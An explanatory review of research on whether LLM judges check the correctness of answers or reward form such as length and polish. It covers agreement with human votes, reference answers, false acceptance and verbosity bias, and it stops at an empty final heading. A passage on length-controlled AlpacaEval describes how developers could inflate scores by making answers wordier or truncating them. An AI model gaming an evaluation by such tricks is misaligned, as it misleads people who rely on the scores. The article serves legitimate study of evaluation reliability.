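# Whether LLM judges assess the correctness of an answer or only its form

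## What an LLM judge does and what checking substance would mean

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, that marks the answers of other language models. It may score an answer, accept or reject it, or pick the better of two. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of the practice. A simple program can mark a multiple-choice test, but an open question has too many acceptable answers for that, and human markers are slow and expensive. The study tried LLM judges for these reasons, which still hold.

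An LLM judge may check whether an answer is correct and its reasoning is sound. It may also reward length, tidy formatting, confident wording and other features common in good answers, and a reader can't tell from a single score which of these the judge did.

Benchmarks use these scores to rank models, and companies use them to test products. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people who build AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out multi-step tasks. Of the 31 respondents with working systems who answered the question on evaluation, 52% used an LLM judge and 74% used human review. Every interviewed team that used a judge also had people check outputs. Some sent staff the answers with low confidence scores and a random sample of the rest.

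Developers also use judges in training, where the judge's score is the reward and the model learns to produce whatever scores well. In mathematics and coding, a program can often compute the reward by checking the answer against a known solution. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains that for open-ended tasks, developers have turned to criteria scored by an LLM judge, which makes the training depend heavily on how good the judge is.

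### How a judge is set up

The judge is often an ordinary chatbot model given written instructions, called a prompt. In their default prompt for comparing two answers, Zheng and colleagues told the model to act as an impartial judge and to consider "helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity, and level of detail". After reading the user's question and the two answers, the model writes a short explanation and then a verdict of A, B or a tie. They also told the model not to let length influence the result, which partly conflicts with the request to weigh depth and detail. Accuracy is only one of six criteria, so a judge could follow this prompt and still prefer a full answer with a small error to a brief correct one.

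The judge can instead score one answer at a time, on a scale of 1 to 10 in the same study. This requires fewer judgments when there are many systems to rank, because comparing every pair takes 45 comparisons per question for 10 systems and 4,950 for 100. But separate scores can miss small differences between two answers, and they tend to shift when the judge model is replaced.

Many developers now add a rubric, a list of criteria for the question at hand. In *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026), a method for training models with rubric scores, the judge marks each criterion as met (1) or not met (0), and the score is the weighted share of criteria met:

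$$s = \frac{\sum_k w_k a_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here $a_k$ is the mark on criterion $k$ and $w_k$ is its weight. The criteria can cover very different things. The rubric-writing instructions in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) include "essential" criteria for critical facts and safety, "important" ones for reasoning and completeness, and "optional" ones for style and extra depth. Suppose a rubric has one criterion of each kind, with weights of 3, 2 and 1. In a plain weighted average, an answer that gets the critical fact wrong but is complete and well written still scores 3 out of 6. Even with a rubric, the judge still has the hard task of determining whether a criterion such as "states the correct dose" is true of the answer.

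The judge's task is different when it has a reference answer, a known correct answer to compare with. In *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (October 2026), a study of model training, a program first tries to match the model's answers to mathematics questions to the reference symbolically. An OpenAI model called GPT-5.6-luna decides whether the two are equivalent only when the reference is a description in words, which no program can match. For most search questions, the same judge sees only the answers that failed an exact match, so that it can accept correct answers that are worded differently. A judge without a reference has to know the correct answer already or work it out. Most judges must do so from the text they are given, though *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, describes a newer kind that can run its own checks before giving a verdict.

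### Form, correctness and sound reasoning

Take the question "What is 16/64 in lowest terms?" and three answers to it.

- **Plain and correct.** "1/4."
- **Polished and wrong.** Under a heading and in numbered steps, the answer names 16 as the greatest common divisor, divides top and bottom by it, and presents 1/3 in bold.
- **Correct by a false step.** The answer strikes out the 6 in 16 and the 6 in 64, and gets 1/4.

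Form is how an answer is presented, including its length, layout, tone, confidence, citations and fluency. Substance is what the answer says, including its correctness (whether the final answer is true) and the soundness of its reasoning (whether the steps support that answer). For example, striking out the 6s in 16/64 gives the correct result, 1/4, but only by luck, since the same method turns 16/65 into 1/5, which is false. A judge that rewards form will favor a polished answer over this one, even if the polished answer gives the wrong result for 16/64. A judge that only compares final answers with a reference will reject the polished answer but accept the one that strikes out the 6s. To detect the faulty method, a judge has to check the steps.

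The digit-striking example comes from *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The researchers collected correct answers with unsound working from a small model and sorted them into six types. In some, the model tested a few cases and declared a general rule. In others, it divided by $x$ without checking that $x$ was not zero, or wrote down the right answer after steps that did not lead to it. This last type is the "Miracle Step" of the title, and the researchers suspect that the model had often memorized the answer. On 32 questions that the small model had only ever got right through unsound working, the rate of such faults was 4 in 29 for GPT-5, 8 in 27 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 12 in 25 for o4-mini. These rates can't be applied to ordinary questions today, because the researchers picked the questions to provoke the fault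 and the models date from 2025. But they show that a correct final answer is weak evidence of sound working, even from a strong model.

### Two tests of a judge

A judge that checks substance should keep its verdict when only the form of an answer changes, and change it when the substance changes in a way that matters. Invariance is how often a judge does the first, and sensitivity is how often it does the second. Adding a heading to the plain answer above should not alter its mark, but changing "1/4" to "1/3" should make the judge reject an answer it had accepted.

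*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which states both tests as probabilities, observes that the size of an edit doesn't determine whether the verdict should change. Rewriting a whole paragraph can leave the correct verdict the same, while changing two words can reverse it. Whether the verdict should change also depends on what the judge is supposed to assess. Rewriting a formal answer in a casual tone should not affect its score for correctness, but it should change its score for tone.

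Neither test is enough without the other. A judge that returns "correct" for every answer has perfect invariance, because changes to layout, length or tone never alter its verdict. But it has zero sensitivity, because it still returns "correct" when a right answer is replaced with a wrong one. Chen and colleagues compare it to a thermometer stuck at one reading. A judge that reverses its verdict after any edit has perfect sensitivity and no invariance. A study that finds a judge unaffected by length and formatting has therefore ruled out one fault, but the judge may still be bad at recognizing wrong answers.

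### The first studies

Zheng and colleagues built MT-bench, a set of 80 two-part questions on subjects from writing to mathematics, and had six models answer them. They asked 58 people, mostly graduate students, to vote on which of two answers was better, and compared the roughly 3,000 votes with the verdicts of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. When ties were excluded, GPT-4 agreed with the human voters 85% of the time, and the voters agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%, compared with 33% for random voting. GPT-4 agreed with the voters about 70% of the time when the two models were similar in quality and nearly 100% of the time when one was far better.

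The same study named the first biases in LLM judges. Position bias is a preference for the answer shown first or last, which is a separate fault from confusing form with substance. Verbosity bias is a preference for longer answers. To test for it, the researchers took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword the items, and put the reworded items in front of the originals, which made the answers longer without adding information. GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version in 91.3% of cases, while GPT-4 preferred it in 8.7%. The researchers also suspected that judges favor their own answers, but had too little data to tell.

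Their most telling result on correctness comes from ten mathematics questions, each judged in both orders. GPT-4 passed a wrong answer as right in 14 of 20 trials. Instructing it to solve the problem first reduced this to 6, and having it solve the problem separately, then showing it that solution as a reference, reduced it to 3. One question asked for the total price of five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45. Given only the question, GPT-4 could work out the correct answer, $280. When it was also shown answers of $115 and $295, it declared $295 correct and wrote that 100 + 90 + 90 came to 295. Twenty trials on a 2023 model are weak evidence of how often this happens now, but they do show that a model able to solve a problem may still misjudge answers to it.

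In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 write 12 versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions. The versions differed in length, in the number and seriousness of deliberate factual errors, and in the quality of the English. They then corrected the answers by hand. Crowd workers, experts (people with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country), GPT-4 and Claude-1 compared the answers in pairs. Wu and Aji converted the outcomes into Elo ratings, the system used in chess, in which a lead of 110 points means an expected win rate of about 65%. The last column of the table below comes from a second run, in which GPT-4 judged only accuracy. Ratings are comparable only within a column.

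| Version of the answer | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 | GPT-4, accuracy only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 | 1200 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 | 1158 |
| Several minor errors, about 100 words | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 | 993 |
| Several major errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 | 794 |
| No factual errors, poor grammar, about 100 words | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 | 1018 |

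GPT-4's ratings of long answers in good English fell steeply as the errors got worse. But it rated a long answer with several minor errors above a short correct one, while the experts rated the two about equal. It also rated a fluent answer with major errors above an accurate one in bad grammar, while the experts rated the accurate one well above the fluent one. In some cases, Wu and Aji found, GPT-4 detected the major errors in a long answer and still preferred it to the short correct one.

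When GPT-4 judged accuracy alone, it put both accurate answers back above the faulty ones. The problem therefore came partly from the original prompt, which asked for a single verdict on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail. A judge can have the information needed to rank answers by correctness but fail to reflect it in an overall score.

### Agreement with human votes

The crowd workers did worse than either model at separating true from false. They rated the long correct answer only 66 points above the one with major errors, an expected win rate of about 59%. This is a problem because people usually check a judge against human votes. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) describes the common routine of measuring how often the judge agrees with people on a sample, then letting it replace them once agreement passes some threshold.

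In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) apply measurement theory, the study of whether scores measure what they are supposed to, to LLM judges. They distinguish reliability, which random error reduces, from validity, which systematic error reduces. A judge that always favors the longer answer may be perfectly reliable without being valid. The case for LLM judges has rested mainly on convergent validity, the principle that a new measure is valid if it correlates with an accepted measure of the same thing. That argument fails if the accepted measure is unsound, and Chehbouni and colleagues argue that human ratings of text often are, because researchers define their criteria vaguely and raters interpret them differently.

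One of their examples is SummEval, a widely used set of summaries with human ratings. Its raters scored fluency from 1 to 5, using a definition about the grammar and writing of individual sentences. Three later studies tested LLM judges on fluency with this set. One used that definition, another used its own and the third gave none, and the scales also differed. A correlation between the human and LLM scores could reflect many things besides a shared judgment of fluency.

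The gap is wider for correctness, because voters in the 2023 studies chose the answer they thought better and did not have to establish which one was true. Zheng and colleagues acknowledged that their measure combined accuracy with relevance and creativity. The headline figure of 80% agreement also excludes ties. Wu and Aji found only slight agreement between GPT-4 and their crowd workers, and they attributed the contrast to the treatment of ties, since agreement in the earlier study falls to around 60% when ties count. They call that slightly better than guessing, which is too harsh when chance is 33%, but 60% is still far too low to justify replacing human judges.

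Agreement among LLM judges is also weak evidence that they assess correctness. GPT-4 and Claude-1 agreed far more closely with each other than either did with any group of people, and *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026) reports that agreement among judges often rests on shared surface cues.

Chen and colleagues found that simple statistical models using only surface features, such as length, punctuation and formatting, reproduced 67.4% of the human votes in MT-bench. This does not prove that the voters were rewarding form, because better language models often write longer and more orderly answers too. But it means that a judge could reach that level of agreement without understanding the answers. Suppose the correct answer is also the better presented one in 90 of 100 pairs. A judge that looks only at presentation will be right 90% of the time, and so might a judge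 that works through every answer and sometimes makes mistakes. Distinguishing the two judges requires looking at the ten pairs in which the wrong answer is better presented.

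## What a judge can know when it is not given the answer

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, propose that a judge given only a question and an answer solves the question itself and checks whether the answer matches its own. On this view, a judge can recognize correct answers only to the extent that it can produce them. The researchers wanted to know whether a judge could replace an answer key in a system that repeatedly rewrites an AI agent's instructions and keeps the versions that score better.

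### The solve-then-compare model

Suppose a question has $k$ possible answers, of which one is correct. The model makes three assumptions.

1. The judge works out its own answer, uninfluenced by the answer it is marking, and is right with probability $c$, its competence.
2. When the judge is wrong, it is equally likely to choose any of the $k-1$ wrong answers.
3. The judge accepts an answer if it matches its own and rejects it otherwise.

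If the answer under review is correct, the judge accepts it whenever its own answer is correct, which happens with probability $c$. If the answer is wrong, the judge accepts it only if it has made the same mistake. It must have gone wrong, with probability $1-c$, and then chosen this particular wrong answer out of $k-1$. So:

$$P(\text{accept} \mid \text{correct}) = c \qquad\qquad P(\text{accept} \mid \text{wrong}) = \frac{1-c}{k-1}$$

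On multiple-choice questions with four options, a judge that picks the right option 70% of the time accepts 70% of correct answers and 0.3/3 = 10% of wrong ones. If half of the answers it marks are correct, seven out of eight that it accepts will be correct. A judge that picks the right option only 25% of the time accepts 25% of correct answers and 0.75/3 = 25% of wrong ones, so its verdict carries no information. The two rates are equal whenever the judge's success rate $c$ is $1/k$, the success rate of blind guessing among $k$ options.

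Free-text questions have so many possible answers that two independent mistakes rarely match, so the rate at which the judge accepts wrong answers falls towards zero. A judge that could solve only 30% of such questions would still reject nearly every wrong answer, but it would also reject 70% of the correct ones. The model therefore predicts that a weak judge of free-text answers will err mainly by rejecting correct ones.

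To put both rates into one figure, the researchers use the probability that a correct answer scores higher than a wrong one, with ties counted as half. Statisticians call this the AUC, and in the model it equals:

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + c - \frac{1-c}{k-1}\right)$$

The 70% judge above has an AUC of 0.8, and the 25% judge has 0.5, the same as a coin toss.

### Where the assumptions fail

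The second assumption fails because language models learn from much of the same text and often make the same mistakes. Suppose the judge is right 60% of the time on four-option questions. If its mistakes are independent of the candidate's, it accepts about 13% of wrong answers. If the two models always choose the same wrong option when they both err, it accepts 40%. If the rate of shared mistakes reaches the judge's own success rate, its verdicts carry no information, however far above guessing it is. Accuracy above $1/k$ is therefore necessary for a useful verdict but not sufficient.

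The first assumption can make a judge look worse than it is, because some answers are easier to check than to find. Factoring 8,051 takes some work, but checking that it equals 83 × 97 takes one multiplication. Similarly, a judge may spot a bad step in a proof it could not have written. Chen, Wei and colleagues therefore limit the model to questions with a single answer, marked without a rubric or outside evidence.

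The answer under review can also influence the judge's own solution. The researchers expect this to help on balance, since a candidate's working gives the judge something to follow. But it can also hurt. GPT-4 solved the bookshop problem alone, then endorsed a wrong total it was shown. The important measure is how often the judge gets the right answer while marking, which may differ from its score when it takes the test itself.

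A real judge with low competence might approve everything, reject everything, choose at random or favor the longer answer. The model's equations fit all of these behaviors, so the model does not show that judges rely on form when they don't know the answer. It also doesn't cover whether the reasoning is sound, because it compares only final answers.

### How well the model predicts real verdicts

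Chen, Wei and colleagues tested the model on answers by Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, with the larger Claude Sonnet as judge. Sonnet itself solved 27% of a set of five-option research mathematics questions, 57% of a set of free-text factual questions and 63% of GPQA-Diamond, a four-option test of graduate-level science. From these scores the model predicts AUCs of at most 0.54, 0.78 and 0.75, since shared mistakes and random noise can only lower them. The observed values were 0.49, 0.74 and 0.74. On the mathematics questions, where Sonnet did barely better than guessing, its verdicts were no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones.

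With Haiku as the judge on GPQA-Diamond, the researchers measured 0.79, above the model's upper limit of 0.69. They suspect that differences in difficulty between questions inflated the figure. A judge that approves answers to easy questions and rejects answers to hard ones will be right more often than not, even if it never reads the answers. Comparing correct and wrong answers only within the same question removes this effect, and doing so reduced Sonnet's AUC on the factual questions from 0.86 to 0.74. This was impossible on GPQA-Diamond, which had only one answer per question. The Haiku result is therefore weaker evidence against the limit, and Sonnet's apparent success on the same test is also less certain.

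The same study warns against inferring a judge's competence from its published test scores. Sonnet scored 84% on GPQA-Diamond, excluding questions on which it ran out of space before answering. It scored 63% with those counted as failures, and 55% on similar questions that it was less likely to have seen in training.

A judge's competence is most in doubt when developers use it to evaluate a new model that may be better than the judge. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (2025) proves that when the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, any statistical correction of its verdicts can at most halve the number of true labels needed.

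### What changes when the judge has a reference

If a judge grades badly because it doesn't know the answer, giving it a reference answer should fix the problem. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 160 business and finance questions, which professionals wrote and answered from scratch, and 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-bench. Six models answered every question, and three people marked each of the 1,200 answers for correctness, counting an answer as wrong if it contained a single error. Five of the six models then judged the answers. The researchers measured the judges' agreement with the human markers using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

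Without a reference, the judges agreed well with the experts only on questions they could answer themselves. On questions that GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model, could not answer, its agreement with the experts on which of two answers was correct fell from a kappa of 0.86 to 0.16 when it used its own answer as the reference. An expert's reference restored much of the agreement on these same questions, which suggests that agreement was low because the judge lacked knowledge, not just because questions it cannot answer tend to be harder in general. With an expert's reference, even the small Qwen 2.5 7B could mark more accurately than GPT-4o without one.

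The content of the reference also mattered. On the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, kappa was 0.69 with an expert's reference, 0.61 with GPT-4o's own correct answer and 0.46 with no reference. With a reference taken from a different question, kappa was 0.50, little different from having no reference. With a reference that experts had edited to be wrong while keeping its style, it fell to 0.21. References can also contain unintentional errors. Krumdick and colleagues checked the 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for their MT-bench questions and found that 15 were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning.

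A much stronger judge than these older ones shows the same dependence. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (Han, Zhou and Yuan, 2026) used 755 questions about perovskite solar cells. Typical questions asked for the median efficiency of a group of devices or the number of papers meeting some condition. A program computed the reference answers from 45,441 device records. Six systems built on the open model Qwen3-14B produced 4,530 answers, of which 20.4% were correct. Three judges marked each answer with the reference, with the material the system had retrieved, or with neither.

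| Judge | What it saw besides question and answer | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Reference | 0.1% | 2.3% | 0.98 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Retrieved material | 8.9% | 33.2% | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Nothing | 11.1% | 30.7% | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-14B | Reference | 10.3% | 16.6% | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-14B | Retrieved material | 30.1% | 40.9% | 0.23 |
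| Qwen3-14B | Nothing | 45.7% | 41.1% | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-8B | Reference | 17.0% | 7.3% | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-8B | Retrieved material | 25.6% | 44.5% | 0.25 |
| Qwen3-8B | Nothing | 58.0% | 22.4% | 0.11 |

The retrieved passages hardly helped Opus, because it couldn't determine a median over hundreds of papers from eight excerpts. Without the reference, Opus put overall accuracy at 23.0%, close to the true 20.4%, but only because the wrong answers it accepted nearly offset the correct ones it rejected. A judge can therefore estimate overall accuracy well while misjudging many individual answers.

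No judge could work out most of these answers from memory, yet Opus did surprisingly well without help. Part of its success may come from recognizing which answers were likely to be right. The best of the six systems could query the database directly and was correct 52.6% of the time, while the worst had no access to any source and was correct 4.2% of the time. A judge could therefore beat chance by accepting every answer that looked like a database result, without checking any of them. Opus accepted 46.6% of the database system's wrong answers, compared with 6% to 11% for the systems that searched text. The study's totals imply that it also accepted about 84% of the database system's correct answers, so it did distinguish right from wrong to some extent. On questions about trends or comparisons between materials, however, its unaided verdicts agreed with the truth no better than chance.

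Unaided, both Qwen judges ranked the system with no sources first. Qwen3-14B accepted 67.9% of that system's wrong answers, and Qwen3-8B accepted 91.3%. Han and colleagues treat this as a failure to detect invention, but shared mistakes could also explain it. Qwen3-14B had written those answers from memory and had only the same memory to check them against when it judged them.

### When the reference is wrong

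A judge given a correct solution can agree closely with human markers either by checking the answer or by only matching it to the solution. Giving the judge a false solution helps separate the two. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, ran this test on 1,151 physics questions from British school exams and university textbooks. GPT-3.5 had written the answers, and three human markers had graded them. Five models marked the answers with no solution, with the correct solution and with a false one. DeepSeek-V3.2, one of the five, had made the false solutions by making simple changes to the correct ones, such as doubling the main number or flipping its sign. The table gives the average gap between the judge's mark and the human mark, as a share of the marks available. The human markers' average gap from their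 majority verdict was 0.051.

| Judge | No solution | Correct solution | False solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.131 | 0.083 | 0.381 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.120 | 0.065 | 0.249 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.092 | 0.070 | 0.216 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.185 | 0.112 | 0.369 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.112 | 0.101 | 0.384 |

Every judge did worse when given a false reference solution than when given none. On five questions, all five judges gave zero to an answer that the human markers had given full marks. The judges were evidently deferring to the solution on questions they could often mark correctly without it. This was partly because the instructions told them to compare each answer with the solution and to be strict. They also had to return a mark without first writing out any reasoning, so they had little chance to notice that the solution was wrong.

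The judges deferred only partly to the false solutions. The rank correlation between their marks and the human marks, where 1 means an identical order, fell only from 0.89 to 0.72 for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 0.87 to 0.74 for Gemini 3 Pro. If the judges had only matched answers to the false solutions, they would have failed most good answers, and their ranking would have had little relation to the human one.

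Judges sometimes err in the opposite direction and ignore the reference. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the correct references for factual questions with other names or terms. They told the judges to mark by the reference provided, so an answer that matched the replacement should have passed. On a set of science questions with random replacements, GPT-4o's accuracy at following the reference fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, mostly because it rejected answers that matched the replacement. The newer GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. Accuracy fell by 49 percentage points for the ordinary version of Qwen-3-30B, but by 14 for the version that reasons before answering.

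The effect almost disappeared when the replacement matched what the judge had learned in training, so the conflict between the two caused it. This probably explains much of the contrast with the physics results. A judge has probably learned a well-known scientific term and can detect an absurd substitute, but it hasn't learned the answer to a particular calculation and would have to redo it to detect a doubled number. Plausible replacements also caused smaller drops than random ones for most judges. A judge that overrules a wrong reference is checking substance, but the same habit will make its grades wrong when the reference is correct and the judge's training is out of date.

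References help less when a question has no agreed answer. Yeadon and colleagues also had the five models mark short physics essays. Five human markers barely agreed on which essays were better. Showing the models sample essays with their marks cut the average error of their combined mark from 13.4 to 3.2 points out of 100, less than the average gap of 6.8 points between two human markers. The models had learned where marks usually fall, but their ranking of the essays was still unrelated to the human ranking.

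### Which way judges err

If judges only solved each question and compared their answer with the one being judged, they would reject many correct free-text answers and accept few wrong ones. Opus 5.5 roughly fits this pattern on the solar cell questions, but the unaided Qwen3-8B rejects only 22% of correct answers and accepts 58% of wrong ones. In some studies, accepting wrong answers, called false acceptance, is the more common error.

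*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) found the largest gap between how often judges recognize valid answers and how often they catch invalid ones. Fourteen models wrote comments to help school students find the mistakes in 366 of their programs, and the same models then judged whether the comments were valid. Human experts checked the comments by six of the models. Most judges recognized over 96% of the valid comments but caught fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid comments, 53.5%, but recognized the fewest valid ones, 83.8%.

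Overall accuracy doesn't show this, because only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid. A judge that approved every comment without reading it would be right about 92.5% of the time. One that recognized 96% of valid comments and caught 25% of invalid ones would be right about 91% of the time.

The solve-then-compare model doesn't strictly apply here, since there are many valid comments on a faulty program. But the judges' mistakes are harder to excuse than those on the solar cell questions, because the judges were given the evidence they needed. Some of the invalid comments referred to code that was not in the student's program, which a judge can check by reading the program. Jain and colleagues call the tendency to approve nearly everything "agreeableness". It differs from rewarding form, because an agreeable judge will approve a plainly worded mistake as well as a polished one.

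In the physics study, the imbalance was much smaller. When the judges were not given a solution, all five gave full marks to 13 answers that the human markers had given zero, and zero to nine that the human markers had given full marks. Yeadon and colleagues attribute the 13 to plausible appearance, such as sensible units and scientific notation. But one of their examples suggests another cause. The question asked for the total force on the bottom of a swimming pool, and the answer gave only the force of the water, about 4.2 million newtons. Including the air pressing down on the water brings the total to 28 million. A judge that solved the problem itself could easily leave out the air too, and would then accept the answer because it matched its own. Either cause would lead to the same verdict here, and only a test that varied the presentation could distinguish them.

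Some of the nine undermarked answers differed from the textbook only by rounding. One question asked how much longer a 100-meter soccer field is than a 100-yard football field. The textbook gives 9.4 yards. Without the textbook solution, all five judges gave zero to an answer of 9.361 yards. When the judges were given the correct solution, cases of unanimous overmarking fell from 13 to two, but cases of undermarking rose from nine to 12, possibly because the solution gave the judges a stricter template to match.

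Even with a reference, a judge can still accept wrong answers more often than it rejects correct ones. On the solar cell questions, Qwen3-8B accepted 17.0% of wrong answers and rejected 7.3% of correct ones when given the reference. Since it had the correct answer, the lack of one can't fully explain this tendency.

Instructions also affect how strictly weaker judges grade. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 small open models as judges on eight sets of questions in mathematics, science and general reasoning, and always gave them the reference answer. The best, Microsoft's Phi-4, was right 89.6% of the time. When the researchers told LLaMA-3.1-8B to be lenient and forgive errors, its accuracy fell from 86.8% to 76.6%, apparently because it began to pass wrong answers that showed a reasonable attempt. The same instruction changed Qwen3-14B's accuracy by only 0.1 percentage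 points.

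## Whether judges still prefer longer answers

The first LLM judges favored longer answers. In the padding test by Zheng and colleagues, every judge but GPT-4 nearly always chose the longer list. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (Saito, Wataoka and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 on ordinary prose. A small open model wrote 100 answers to each of three creative tasks, such as a blog post about a trip to Hawaii, and GPT-4 compared pairs of these answers in both orders. When the lengths differed enough, GPT-4 almost always chose the longer answer.

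Saito and colleagues pointed out that the longer posts may really have been better, so they turned to conversations on which people had already voted. People tended to prefer the longer conversation, but GPT-4 preferred it more strongly. It usually agreed with people who had chosen the longer conversation, but much less often with those who had chosen the shorter. In *PARIKSHA* (2024), a multilingual study, however, LLM judges chose the longer of two answers about 60% of the time when they differed by 40 to 100 words, and people did so slightly more often.

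### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

The best-known attempt to remove the effect of length was made on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 typical user instructions. The model under test and a fixed baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, answer each instruction. A judge, also based on GPT-4 Turbo, compares the two answers, and the tested model's score is its average probability of winning. The designers had left length uncontrolled because people in their data showed a similar preference for longer answers. Once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, developers could raise their scores by making their models wordier.

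Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. They fitted a logistic regression, a standard model for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, to the judge's verdicts:

$$P(\text{win}) = \text{logistic}\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m-\theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi \tanh\Big(\frac{\text{len}(z_m)-\text{len}(z_b)}{\text{SD}}\Big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

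The logistic function turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. The first term is the difference in overall strength between the model $m$ and the baseline $b$. The middle term divides the difference in length between the two answers, $z_m$ and $z_b$, by the standard deviation (SD) of such differences. The tanh function squeezes the result into the range from −1 to 1, so making an already long answer longer adds little. The coefficient $\phi$ measures how strongly length affects the verdicts on this model. The last term allows for the difficulty $\gamma_x$ of instruction $x$, which may affect the two models differently.

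If the answers are equally long, the middle term is zero. Dubois and colleagues therefore delete it, compute the probability for each instruction from the other two terms, and average the results.

Suppose a model's strength term is −0.4, its length coefficient is 1 and the instruction term is 0. If its answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the length term is tanh(1) = 0.76. The sum is 0.36, which gives a 59% chance of winning. At equal length, the length term is 0 and the chance is 40%, so the model would be expected to lose most of its comparisons. Doubling the original difference in length would raise its chance only from 59% to 64%.

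The researchers tested how easily developers could manipulate the score by asking several models to answer either "with as much detail as possible" or as concisely as they could while still giving the necessary information. The table shows the win rates in percent.

| Model | Score | Concise | Standard | Verbose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | Original | 22.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 |
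| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | Corrected | 41.9 | 50.0 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Original | 13.7 | 18.3 | 24.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Corrected | 23.0 | 23.7 | 23.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | Original | 9.2 | 15.7 | 24.4 |
| Claude 2.1 | Corrected | 18.2 | 25.3 | 30.3 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | Original | 9.4 | 15.8 | 23.2 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | Corrected | 21.6 | 30.2 | 33.8 |

One sentence in the prompt could move GPT-4 Turbo's original AlpacaEval score by 41 points, but it moved the length-corrected score by 10. The correction also raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. Chatbot Arena is a website where users vote on answers from two anonymous models. The corrected score therefore predicts those votes better, but Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that the voters may also reward surface features.

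The length correction introduced a new way to cheat. A developer could cut a model's answers to a few characters, except where they were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression would then attribute the losses to length and predict a high win rate at equal length. This trick raised the score of one doctored set of GPT-4 answers from 3.7% to 25.9%. Adding a penalty on large length coefficients reduced the gain, but the score was still 12.2%.

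### When extra words add information

The regression doesn't show why longer answers win. If they win because they contain more useful facts, deleting the length term also removes credit for those facts. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) tried to identify the cause in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, using an earlier version of GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. Answers that repeated the same text three times lost to the originals more often than they won, and so did answers full of broad, unrelated details. When the researchers asked for answers that covered all relevant aspects, the longer answers won. They conclude that length matters mainly because longer answers usually carry more information. But they measured information by entropy, which reflects how unpredictable the text is. An invented detail can add as much entropy as a true one, so their result doesn't show that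 the judge checked whether the extra information was correct.

Length and quality can be almost impossible to separate in existing data. In 99.3% of the pairs that *JudgmentBench* (2026) used to compare ways of rating quality, the answer designed to be better was also the longer one. A program that always picked the longer answer would therefore have outscored the human annotators, who chose the better answer 66.9% of the time. *JudgmentBench* later generated new answers to reverse which one was longer, but cautions that this may also have changed the quality, because a model that has to meet a word count writes different content.

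Researchers therefore also edit existing answers, and the kind of edit determines how a judge should assess the edited answer. For example, the original answer might be "Water boils at 100°C at sea level. It boils at a lower temperature on a mountain."

- **Padding** repeats what the answer already says, for example by adding "In other words, 100°C is its boiling point at sea level." The judge's verdict on correctness should stay the same.
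- **Elaboration** adds explanation or detail, such as the fact that air pressure falls with height. The verdict may reasonably change, because the new material can make the answer more useful or introduce an error.
- **Truncation** removes part of the answer, such as the second sentence. A judge of completeness should notice the loss, but a judge of correctness should still accept what remains if it answers the question.

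*BabelJudge* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, makes two of these edits mechanically, by appending repeated sentences or deleting sentences from the end. Padding is harder to distinguish from elaboration when a model is asked to lengthen an answer, because it may add more than repetition.

### A 2026 audit and the studies that edit length

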